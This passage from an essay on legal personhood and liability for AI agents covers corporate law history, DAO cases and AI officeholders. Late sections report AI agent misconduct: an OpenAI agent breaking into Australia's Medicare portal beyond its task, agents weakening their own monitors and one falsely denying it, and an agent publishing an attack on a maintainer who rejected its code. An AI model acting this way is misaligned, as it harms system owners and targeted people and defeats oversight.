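In February 2017, the European Parliament considered the opposite approach when it passed a resolution asking the European Commission to study the civil liability of robots. The resolution listed options ranging from compulsory insurance to a special legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause", as *Tool or Colleague?* quotes the text. The resolution could not create such a status, because the Parliament can only ask the Commission to propose legislation.

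In 2018, hundreds of experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against giving robots legal personality. They argued that robots with the status of natural persons would hold human rights, including rights to dignity and citizenship. The company model, they said, assumes that there are people behind the legal person to represent and direct it, and a trust would still need a human trustee. They concluded that legal personality for a robot was "inappropriate whatever the legal status model".

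The letter's point that companies need people behind them may be out of date, since Argentina's original bill and Bayern's memberless LLC both try to do without them. But opponents of electronic personhood prevailed in the EU. The Commission never proposed it, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself adopted a resolution stating that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The EU's 2024 AI Act instead places duties on the companies and people who supply and use AI systems.

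This history counts against the idea that a first step towards AI personhood inevitably leads to the next. The Parliament took a first step in 2017 and reversed it within four years. But it had only suggested the idea, and a legal status that companies were already using to limit their liability would have had more defenders.

### What a ban would leave undone

Suppose Utah's law applies to the storage business, and the agent has no traceable owner. The agent still has the key to its wallet and can sell storage, because neither requires anyone to recognise it as a person. Under the law, the agent doesn't own the money, but the law doesn't identify who does or who will repay the customers. *Your Software Could Have More Rights Than You* (Yampolskiy, 2019) also doubts that legislators could keep AIs out of legal entities in practice, since they would have to change company law in many jurisdictions.

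A broad ban could remove useful remedies. A Utah court might have to refuse both the duty-based status in *Self-Sovereign Agent* and Leibo and colleagues' plan for suing an ownerless agent like a ship, because both treat the agent as something that can owe a duty. The court could probably still seize the wallet as property whose owner was unknown, which is how Alexander and colleagues understand the arrest of a ship. A ban would therefore do less harm if their account of maritime law is right.

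Some critics object mainly to the timing. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) calls the state laws premature and too categorical, and argues that they close the question permanently. That overstates their legal effect, because a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. The criticism is fairer when a bill also declares that AI is not conscious, since a vote can settle who may own property but not whether a scientific claim is true.

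Opponents of AI rights also fear that rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous system. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) attribute this worry to Suleyman, among others, and reply that American law already balances one party's rights against another's safety. They argue that even if some future AI were a natural person, the law could allow a reversible shutdown that preserved the system's stored state, though permanent deletion would be harder to justify. This weakens the claim that rights and an off-switch are incompatible, but it does not show that a court would act in time or that the system would comply.

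### A ban compared with derivative authority

Besides a ban, Hoel and Aguirre recommend requiring any company formed or doing business in a jurisdiction to have an identifiable human who actually controls it and answers for its conduct. A national registry would give each AI agent an identifier, like a car's licence plate, that linked it to a human supervisor. They also suggest that stricter international standards against money laundering could cut M-corps off from banks.

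Hoel and Aguirre would also ban AI reasoning that people can't read and place more liability on developers who build opaque agents. A court trying to establish what an M-corp intended might face millions or even billions of documents recording its AI's reasoning, and some developers are training models to reason in forms that people find harder to read. Readable records would help, but they may be incomplete. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that models often gave an answer because of a hint in the question and then left the hint out of their written reasoning.

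The rule of human control could cover the M-corps that the state bans do not, though Hoel and Aguirre admit that they have not worked out how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another. They also have no solution for people who take money to pose as the accountable human. If someone accepted $100 a year from each of a thousand companies to appear in their records, every company could give a regulator a name without having anyone who understood its business or could stop its agent.

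These measures add a ban to the first position. Under either a ban or derivative authority, the storage agent could not own the wallet in its own right, and its deployer could not treat it as a separate defendant. But a ban on personhood, such as Idaho's statute, need not require anyone to be responsible for an AI agent. An AI could run a memberless company with no principal without becoming a person itself.

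An AI system could have legal personality and still hold only derivative authority. A human employee is a person with rights but uses only the employer's authority when signing a contract for the employer. A legislature could likewise give an AI agent a few rights or duties of its own while requiring it to have a principal who could withdraw its power to trade. State bans on AI personhood would rule out even this arrangement, although the agent would have no undelegated authority to trade.

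## Does the corporation provide a precedent?

Supporters of AI personhood point out that the law already treats companies as persons although they cannot think or feel, so adding AI agents would not be so strange. *Law-Following AI* proposes placing legal duties directly on AI agents, and cites the invention of corporate personhood as a precedent. Opponents reply that companies work as legal persons because there are people in them.

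### What a company does

Suppose three friends run the storage business as an informal partnership. All three own the servers, a customer with a complaint may have to sue all three, and the business may end when one of them dies. If they form a company, the company owns the servers and makes the contracts, so customers deal with one party even if its members change.

A company also separates its own assets from its members'. Limited liability protects the friends' houses if customers sue the company. Likewise, if one friend has gambling debts, the creditors can take that friend's shares but not the company's servers. A supplier can therefore judge whether the company will pay its bills without looking into each owner's private finances.

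None of this requires a company to have a mind, so an AI-run business could benefit from all of it. But these benefits concern what the company owns and owes, and do not determine who makes its decisions.

### From the universitas to the registered company

Roman law treated towns and some associations as a *universitas*, a whole distinct from its members. The jurist Ulpian wrote in the early third century that a debt owed to a universitas is not owed to its members, and that its members do not owe its debts. An earlier jurist, Gaius, explained that such a body had common property, a common chest and a representative who did its business.

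Medieval church lawyers developed a theory to go with the practice. Historians usually credit Pope Innocent IV with describing a corporate body as a *persona ficta*, or fictional person, in the mid-thirteenth century. He was explaining why the Church could not excommunicate a whole cathedral chapter or town. Such a body had no soul to put at risk, though its guilty members did.

For centuries afterwards, an English or American corporation usually needed its own charter from the Crown or a legislature. In 1816 New Hampshire rewrote the 1769 royal charter of Dartmouth College to bring the college under state control. The trustees sued William Woodward, an official who had sided with the state and kept the college's records and seal. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall called a corporation an artificial being "existing only in contemplation of law", with only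 the properties its charter gives it. The US Supreme Court nevertheless ruled against the state, because the charter was a contract and the Constitution forbids states from impairing contracts.

*Dartmouth College* shows that a legislature may not be free to take back a status it has granted. In the same case, Justice Joseph Story suggested that a legislature could avoid this problem by reserving the power to amend a charter when granting it, and many states did so. Any legislature that created a legal status for AI agents would be wise to reserve the same power.

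In the nineteenth century, registration largely replaced individual charters. From 1844, Britain let companies form by registering, but shareholders remained liable for their companies' debts until Parliament allowed limited liability in 1855. In 1897 the House of Lords upheld that protection for Aron Salomon, a boot manufacturer who held 20,001 of his company's 20,007 shares. A company no longer had to be a genuine group of people, though it still needed people to register and run it.

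### Fictions, groups and real entities

Lawyers have three main theories of what a company is, and each has different implications for AI agents.

On the fiction theory, a company is a person only because the law treats it as one. A legislature could treat an AI agent the same way for as long as that was useful, and the agent would have no claim to the status, however intelligent it was. Legal personality is therefore easy to grant, but granting it doesn't mean the agent should act for itself. Friedrich Carl von Savigny, the German jurist most associated with the theory, compared a juristic person to a child, who can own property but needs a guardian to manage it.

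The aggregate theory treats a company as shorthand for its members. The US Supreme Court took this view in 1809, when it used the citizenship of a bank's members to decide whether the bank could sue in federal court. An AI agent has no members whose rights it could exercise. The theory would cover a company that people own and an AI runs, but not Bayern's memberless LLC.

Real entity theorists such as the German legal historian Otto von Gierke held that a group has a will of its own, which the law recognises but does not create. This is the most promising theory for supporters of undelegated authority. If something is a real entity because it can form plans and carry them out, an AI agent may qualify more easily than a dormant company. But Gierke was writing about associations of human beings, and much of his theory's appeal comes from the value of people acting together, which is absent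 in software with no members.

The philosopher John Dewey complained in 1926 that lawyers had used each of these theories to reach opposite results. In *Artificially Intelligent Persons*, Banteka (2021) studied American rulings since 1809 that granted legal personhood to artificial entities, and counted how often courts relied on each condition for it. She found that the courts' approach varied more than many scholars had assumed, and concluded that it does not support personhood for AI. Her findings are a good reason for a court not to extend personhood on its own initiative. They are a weaker argument against legislation, because past rulings don't stop a legislature from creating a new kind of legal person. Banteka asks legislators only to pause before doing so.

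### The people behind idols, waqfs and rivers

Shruti Rajagopalan, a senior research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, argued in 2026 that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents. In her abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, she says that for two thousand years non-human legal persons (the universitas, the corporation, the Hindu idol, the waqf and the river) have acted through human officeholders whom the law can locate, question, prosecute and replace. By contrast, AI agents can act without legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human holds the role that carries responsibility.

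In Indian law, a Hindu deity can own the land and money that worshippers give to its temple. A human, often called a shebait, manages the property. If the shebait is neglectful or has a conflict of interest, a court can let someone else represent the deity. In 1925 the Privy Council, then India's highest court of appeal, heard a family's dispute over where to keep an idol and ordered that a disinterested person represent the idol's interests. In 2019 India's Supreme Court upheld a claim to disputed land at Ayodhya that a human "next friend" had brought on behalf of the deity Ram Lalla.

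A waqf is an Islamic endowment whose founder permanently dedicates property to a purpose such as running a hospital. A manager called a mutawalli collects the rent and spends it on that purpose, and a judge can remove a mutawalli who is dishonest. The waqf is an equally good example of human management, though scholars disagree about how far classical Islamic law treated it as a legal person, so it is a less certain example of legal personality.

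New Zealand's Whanganui River is the clearest example of guardians exercising a non-human person's powers. In 2017 Parliament recognised the river as a legal person called Te Awa Tupua, as part of a settlement with Whanganui Māori. The statute gives the river the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person, but has an office called Te Pou Tupua exercise them in the river's name. Two people hold this office jointly. Māori groups with interests in the river nominate one, and the Crown nominates the other. If a factory poisoned the water, these two guardians could decide to sue, instruct a lawyer and agree a settlement on the river's behalf.

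Appointing guardians does not ensure that legal personhood will work. Also in 2017, the High Court of Uttarakhand, India, declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons and named public officials as their guardians. The state appealed, partly because it was unclear who would have to pay if the rivers flooded and people drowned, and the Supreme Court suspended the ruling within months. Karsten Brensing, who campaigns for AI rights, blames the choice of guardians, who came from the same administration that had failed for decades to control the pollution. His explanation and the state's objection both support Rajagopalan, because they concern the people responsible for the rivers rather than the rivers' legal status.

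Rajagopalan then sorts AI agents by who built and deployed them. One firm may do both, a known developer and a known deployer may share the work, or nobody may be able to identify either. She tests agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability against each arrangement. All five fail in the last one because there is nobody to hold responsible. Making the agent a legal person would not help by itself, because it would supply only "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation". A caption is the heading of a lawsuit that names the parties. The storage customers could name the agent there, but they would still have nobody to question, no money to collect and no way to stop it.

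Her alternative borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, lifecycle traceability and suspension. For the storage agent, this would presumably mean an entry in a register, an identifier that customers could check, insurance or a deposit, a record of every change of operator, and a way for the authorities to halt its business. The aim is to trace responsibility back to a human. Like AULA, the scheme would depend on other parties checking for registration.

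The historical part of the argument proves less than it may seem to. Idols and rivers act through people because they can't act themselves. An AI agent can negotiate a contract and pay a bill, so its supporters can reasonably reply that it doesn't need a guardian for these tasks. Rajagopalan's argument therefore also depends on her claim, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), that AI "can act intelligently, but only humans respond to the incentives the law creates". History can't establish this claim because it is about how AI systems behave.

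The Whanganui's guardians make the decisions that the river cannot. Because the storage agent makes its own decisions, a human officeholder would mainly have to stop it from carrying out bad ones, which requires knowing what it is doing and being able to switch it off.

### Decisions that nobody made

The best reply to Rajagopalan is that a modern company is less human than her account suggests. Philosophers of group agency, notably Christian List and Philip Pettit, have shown how a group can reach a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose a storage company's three directors will move its files to a cheaper provider only if the provider is both reliable and lawful to use. Ana thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is reliable but unlawful, and Carla thinks it is lawful but unreliable. If the board votes on each point separately, both pass by two votes to one, so the company moves its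 files even though Ben and Carla think it should not.

Large firms spread decisions across committees, software and thousands of employees, each of whom sees only part of a decision. When something goes wrong, prosecutors may struggle to find a guilty individual. In 2012 the bank HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion after admitting that it had failed to stop drug cartels from laundering money through its accounts. Prosecutors charged none of its executives. The law professor Brandon Garrett found that prosecutors charged no individual officer or employee in about two-thirds of the federal agreements from 2001 to 2014 that let companies avoid conviction.

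Some companies have no human behind them who can answer for what they do. In an essay introduced on the blog Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson describe an AI agent under a shell company that has a registered owner but can neither satisfy a claim nor provide a real defendant. They count such an agent as "untethered", meaning there is no practical way to trace its acts to someone legally accountable.

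If society tolerates companies whose decisions belong to nobody and whose officers go unpunished, it may seem inconsistent to insist on a human behind every AI agent. In 1986, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined an extreme case, a widget maker called Personless Corporation. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) retells the story. The company's founders retire and professional managers take over. The company then buys back all its shares, dismisses its employees and hands its management to computers. It still enforces its contracts, owns property, gives to local charities and supports political candidates. Dan-Cohen argued that losing its last human changed little about its legal status.

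This is a good argument against thinking that a company must have a human mind inside it. Gervais and Nay draw a similar lesson from how courts impute intent to companies. But the argument doesn't show that the humans are dispensable, because prosecuting them is only one of the four things Rajagopalan says the law can do. In the HSBC case, investigators could question employees, and the bank replaced almost all its senior managers, withheld bonuses and accepted an outside monitor. Nobody could have done any of this to Personless Corporation. The frequent failure to punish officers is a better reason to prosecute more of them than to conclude that companies can do without them.

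Personless Corporation would also conflict with current Delaware law. A Delaware corporation that redeems its shares must leave at least one share with full voting power outstanding, and its directors must be human. LLC law is more flexible, and software comes closer to Dan-Cohen's story under it.

### Critics of corporate personhood

Some opponents of AI personhood see the corporation as a precedent to avoid. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea*, an article about the philosopher Lisa Siraganian's book *The Problem of Personhood*, argues that the rich have long used corporate personhood to gain privileges and escape accountability for their misdeeds. It accuses technology investors of wanting to extend personhood to robots.

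Much of this complaint is about privileges that need not come with legal personality. British companies were separate legal persons for eleven years before their shareholders could obtain limited liability by registering. In California, shareholders had to pay a proportionate share of their companies' debts until 1931. A legislature could likewise let people sue an AI-run business in its own name and collect from its fund, while making its owners pay any shortfall and denying the business any political rights. The critics have a better case about what happens later. Legislators introduced registration to make business easier, and courts afterwards extended companies' rights in ways those legislators had not planned.

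Reyes thinks that neither the debate about companies nor the one about AI can settle the question alone. Courts and legislators have created artificial persons to protect the rights of natural people, to uphold social values and for legal convenience. She would base the treatment of each automated business on how its technology works and whom it affects, rather than apply one theory to all of them. This gives legislatures more work, but it avoids assuming that what suits a company with a thousand shareholders will also suit a wallet connected to a language model.

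### Offices reserved for human beings

Delaware's corporation statute requires every director to be a natural person. The rule reserves a director's authority for someone whom shareholders can sue for disloyalty and a court can remove. Directors may still rely in good faith on expert advice, and they can ask an AI for analysis before they vote. The rule cannot stop them from approving whatever the AI recommends. It also doesn't apply to LLCs, so Delaware's draft bill can put an AI in charge of one without changing the rule for directors.

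Rhee argues in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* that no person or autonomous thing should operate a firm without being subject to legal duties and accountability. On this principle, an AI could manage a firm only once it was capable of being a legal person and there was a legal mechanism for holding it accountable. Until such a mechanism existed, a human-only rule would be a sensible default.

Two governments have announced appointments that seem to ignore any such limit. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would make public contracts free of corruption. Diella began as an assistant on the government's website. Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* notes that Albanian ministers must be mentally competent citizens over 18.

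Diella does not legally hold the office. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the presidential decree appointing the cabinet did not list it as a member, but made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". A month later, DW found no evidence that the system had a real decision-making role. DESIblitz describes a plan for it to assist procurement officials at four stages: drafting the terms of a contract, deciding who may bid, setting a maximum price and checking documents. A human expert would sign off on its recommendation at each stage.

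Later disputes over Diella have also concerned people's conduct. Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) reports that Anila Bisha, an actor, sued the Albanian government, saying that officials had used her face and voice for Diella without her consent. In September 2026, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that investigators were examining alleged bid-rigging at the agency that had developed Diella. The people who build and run a chatbot can be corrupt even though the chatbot itself can't be tempted by a bribe. Rama continued to promote the project, and Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he told the UN General Assembly that month that Diella was meant to make the state more accountable.

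Kazakhstan has gone further, at least formally. Its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that an AI called SKAI had become a "digital independent member" of its board with voting rights. The system analyses the fund's rules and the board's decisions since 2008. It took part in its first meeting, which the prime minister chaired, in October 2025.

The appointment is recorded outside the press release. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as one of eight members, and KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), a stock exchange notice from May, puts the number of board members at "eight people", which is correct only if SKAI is included. Although the fund's announcement called SKAI independent, the four members it classes as independent directors are all human. If all seven humans vote, SKAI cannot pass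 a motion that most of them oppose, but it can turn a four-to-three majority into a tie.

It is harder to find out who is responsible for that vote. Kazakhstan's 2003 law on joint-stock companies reserved board seats for natural persons, although the fund also has its own statute. The fund's description of its board gives no legal basis for SKAI's membership and names no one responsible for SKAI's votes. The government is the sole shareholder and decides who sits on the board, so SKAI's authority comes from the government in any case. The news agency Fergana asked whether the appointment was just a publicity stunt, but SKAI could still have real influence if human directors defer to its analysis.

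On 1 December 2026 Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, criticised Samruk Kazyna for bureaucracy, corruption and ineffective boards. Kemelova (2026) reports in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* that the fund got a new chief executive the same day, and that the government has until the end of March 2027 to assess the performance of its management board and the heads of its companies. Tokayev also wants their pay and bonuses to depend on results. The government could also take away SKAI's seat, but SKAI has no salary to cut, and removing it would not make anyone answer for the votes it had already cast.

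## Cases in which no responsible party was easy to find

SKAI belongs to a fund with a known owner. Other software has broken the law or harmed people when it was unclear who controlled it, and courts and regulators have had to work out whom to pursue.

Victims in such cases may be unable to find anyone behind the software, or may find the person but be unable to prove fault. They may also win in court against a defendant who has no money. Making the software a legal person would give victims a defendant, so it looks most promising when they can find no other.

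### Ooki DAO and its help chat box

From 2019, a company called bZeroX ran a trading platform on the Ethereum blockchain where customers could put down a deposit and borrow to bet on cryptocurrency prices. The platform did not register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, or check who its customers were, although American law requires most platforms of this kind to do both.

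In August 2021 the founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed control of the platform to a DAO, later named Ooki DAO. The CFTC alleged that they expected this to put the platform beyond regulators' reach. The software kept running and collecting fees, but holders of the DAO's tokens now voted on how to run it.

In September 2022 the CFTC settled with bZeroX and its founders, who paid $250,000 according to Blockworks, and sued Ooki DAO on the same day. According to the law firm Proskauer, the CFTC said the DAO had no physical address and no publicly identifiable people. The regulator therefore sent the court papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice on its online forum. The Block's *Judge allows CFTC to serve Ooki DAO members through help chat box* (2022) reports that Judge William Orrick accepted this. He confirmed his decision that December, after hearing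 objections from four outside parties in the crypto industry.

The next question was whether a DAO could be a defendant. The Commodity Exchange Act applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), Judge Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that, on the facts alleged, the DAO was an unincorporated association, roughly a group of people who act together for a common purpose without forming a company. The token holders ran the platform as a group, because they controlled digital keys that could change the code, suspend trading and move customers' funds.

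Nobody appeared in court for the DAO, which Orrick attributed to a "strategic decision". In June 2023 he entered a default judgment, taking the CFTC's factual allegations as true. The judgment imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and ordered the website closed. Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* notes that it did not require anyone to shut down the trading software on the blockchain.

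Finding a defendant was therefore easier than the founders had apparently hoped. Collecting the penalty could be harder, because the judgment is against the DAO and names no individual member who must pay. The judgment is also a fairly weak guide to future cases, because the DAO never argued its side.

### Lido's investors as partners

Andrew Samuels bought about 132 tokens issued by Lido DAO in the spring of 2023 and sold them at a loss that June. Lido pools customers' ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and deposits it to earn them rewards for checking transactions. According to Samuels's complaint, Lido held more than $30 billion in deposits, which would bring in about $50 million a year in fees. Samuels sued, claiming that the tokens were securities that Lido should have registered.

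One of Lido's three founders lived in Cyprus and another in the Cocos Islands, a remote Australian territory. Nobody seemed to know where the third was. Samuels therefore also sued four investment firms that had bought large numbers of tokens. Two of them, Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, had been among the outside parties that objected in the Ooki case.

Lido DAO could not appear in court to argue that it was not a partnership or any other legal entity without undermining that argument. A proposal on Lido's forum, *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, asked token holders to vote to fund someone else to make the argument. A company called Dolphin CL then appeared and told the court that Lido was autonomous software that ran without human management.

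Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* in November 2024. According to the complaint, Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 employees. Chhabria called these "the actions of an entity run by people". Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership even if they never meant to, and each partner can be liable for everything the partnership owes.

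Chhabria let the claims against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly go ahead because the complaint alleged that they took part in Lido's management or planned to. He dismissed the claims against a fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because the complaint included too little about what it had done. DL News stressed that the decision only allowed the case to proceed. Chhabria thought the evidence might show a partnership of the founders alone, or one that included everybody who held a token. In the second case, Samuels would have briefly been a partner in Lido too.

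A private lawsuit over the platform that became Ooki, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, had already raised the question of partnership. A hacker stole about $55 million from the platform's users, and a group of users who together lost about $1.7 million accused the people behind the platform of negligence. In March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego found it plausible that the token holders were partners. None of these rulings is final on the point, but they make a DAO look like a poor way to avoid responsibility, since general partners, unlike a company's shareholders, don't have limited liability.

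### Code that nobody can own

Ooki and Lido both had people who could change how they worked. Tornado Cash is a "mixer", a service that pools users' coins so that outsiders can't easily tell who paid whom. Hackers working for North Korea used it to launder stolen money, and in August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions that barred Americans from dealing with it.

Six users of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, sued the Treasury over its sanctions on the service. They argued that the Treasury may block only "property" and that Tornado Cash's smart contracts were not property because nobody could alter them, according to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024). They lost in the district court, but the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit agreed with them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* on 26 November 2024, according to *Fifth Circuit Holds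 that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* by Levin, McDonald and colleagues.

The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own. 600 Camp's *What is “property”?* (2024) summarises the court's view that even the creators could not own or control code that nobody can change or remove. The developers had permanently given up the power to alter these contracts, and no one could stop others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

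This left the software alone, but two of its developers have been convicted. A Dutch court had convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on two further charges. Both men contested their convictions. Whatever the outcome of those challenges, prosecutors plainly thought the developers could be charged even though they had given up control of the code.

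### From DAOs to AI agents

*Van Loon* matters less for AI agents than it may seem to. Thousands of computers run the Ethereum network, so no single provider can switch off a smart contract on it, but an AI agent usually depends on companies that could cut it off. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* suggests that the court's reasoning would not apply to DAOs that keep some control of their software. By the same logic, the reasoning would not apply to an agent whose operator can rewrite its instructions.

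The ruling would matter if people combined an AI agent with unalterable code, for example by locking its earnings in a smart contract that paid only for more computing. A court might then be able to stop the agent but not redirect the money. Fagan's proposed rule of first possession for untraceable AI would not help, because nobody can take custody of such code.

Ooki is the more useful precedent. Leibo and colleagues argue that an entity can be accountable only if it is "addressable", meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and make it bear consequences. Ooki DAO's chat box, forum, website and treasury were enough to make it addressable. The storage agent would have an email address, a cloud account and a wallet, so a court could send it papers in much the same way. But notice through a chat box was fair because token holders would hear about the lawsuit and could decide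 whether to defend it, whereas notice to the storage agent would inform nobody if no person reads its email.

Orrick's jurisdiction also depended on what people had done in the United States: token holders had voted, Kistner had acted for the DAO and Bean had advertised it. For an agent with no people behind it, a court would have to rely on where its customers were.

Both judges considered who could make decisions about the software, rather than what it was called. That approach works well for AI agents. Someone who pays the storage agent's cloud bill, edits its instructions and withdraws its profits will find it hard to argue that they are not involved.

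The Ooki and Lido cases differ from the storage agent's on the question of fault. Ooki's software did what people had built it to do, and that was unlawful. The complaint against Lido concerned tokens that its founders had deliberately issued. Neither program made open-ended decisions, so no judge had to ask whether anyone could have foreseen what it would do. If the storage agent deletes files that nobody told it to delete, a court might identify the person who runs it and still have to decide whether that person did anything wrong.

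### The Medicare breach

Between about 4 and 5 a.m. eastern Australian time on 19 June 2026, an AI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents the government released in November.

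The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another public body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without a password. It read internal files and settings and created a small test file there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) relays a Guardian report that the agent also reached three other systems.

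OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the message the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Nobody has disputed whose agent it was. But for nearly three months the Australian government did not know there was anything to investigate, and it found out because OpenAI chose to disclose it. A developer that kept poorer records or stayed quiet might have left Services Australia with an unexplained test file and no idea who was responsible.

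VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026) reports that the news caused widespread shock, partly because Medicare manages health data for more than 27 million people. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Some experts argued that it should, as Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new internal controls, according to White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. By November it was clear that the company would face no criminal penalties.

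The most likely obstacle was proving fault. One of Australia's main hacking offences requires that a person intend to access restricted data and know that the access is unauthorised. To convict a company, prosecutors normally also have to connect the offence to its board, senior managers or corporate culture. OpenAI ran the agent, but nobody there seems to have known at the time what it was doing in Australia. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, appeared to have this difficulty in mind when he said there should never be an argument that someone "didn't know the computer was loaded".

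The government's inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its own procedures for malicious hackers and that they did not suit this kind of incident.

Albanese's government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Under one, it will consider requiring AI companies to report safety incidents by a fixed deadline. Another proposes exploring a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if it was responsible for developing an AI model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

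Under an offence like this, prosecutors would ask what precautions OpenAI took before it gave internet access to an agent that lacked the usual safeguards. They would not need to show that anybody intended the break-in. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose staff or associates bribe foreign officials. Most of the evidence about precautions would be in the company's own files, so the offence would be much easier to enforce if companies also had a duty to report.

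The Australian government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027 and create a dedicated regulator, with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed rules. AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because he thinks the companies are almost too rich to fine.

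### OpenAI's list of incidents

The Medicare breach was one of several reported incidents. Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. According to ABC News, on 20 October the company described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. The Australian review also mentions similar incidents at Anthropic.

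The list is good evidence that agents sometimes do serious things that nobody asked for. It is much weaker evidence about agents whose operators can't be found. OpenAI can be named in every entry because the agents were its own, and it found the Medicare breach by searching its own records. Those records would show no trace of an agent that somebody runs at home on a freely downloadable model.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

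An AI agent whose operator was unknown drew attention in February 2026. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, rejected the change because the project had set that task aside for human newcomers. The agent then looked up information about him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position.

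Shambaugh, who told the story on his own blog, could not find out who was running the agent. It used OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers, so no company supervised it. Some days later, a person claiming to be the operator came forward anonymously, described the agent as a social experiment, and denied telling it to write the post. This person also shared the agent's standing instructions, which encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not to back down.

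Those instructions make the operator seem more responsible. Nobody ordered an attack on Shambaugh, but an agent set up to be stubborn and given a blog and little supervision was fairly likely to pick a fight with someone.

The dispute does not appear to have reached a court. Under American procedure, Shambaugh could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a judge to order the websites hosting the agent's accounts to hand over the account holder's details. Those details might have been false. If they were real, he would still have had to prove defamation, which is difficult when much of a text is opinion. The operator might also have had little money.

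There seems to be no reported judgment in which a claim about an AI agent failed because the victim couldn't find its operator. This is only weak evidence that the problem is rare, because victims who don't know whom to sue will seldom start a case, so most of these failures would not appear in court records.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers were discussing this kind of problem long before AI agents were commercially available. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour if that person could control the machine and predict what it would do. Matthias argued that a machine that keeps learning after it goes into use can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. It would then be unjust, he argued, to blame either of them for harm the machine did.

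In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. Suppose such a weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it might choose badly, and the commander who sent it out did not pick the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought waging war justly requires someone to be responsible for deaths like these, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons. His argument does not support making them legal persons.

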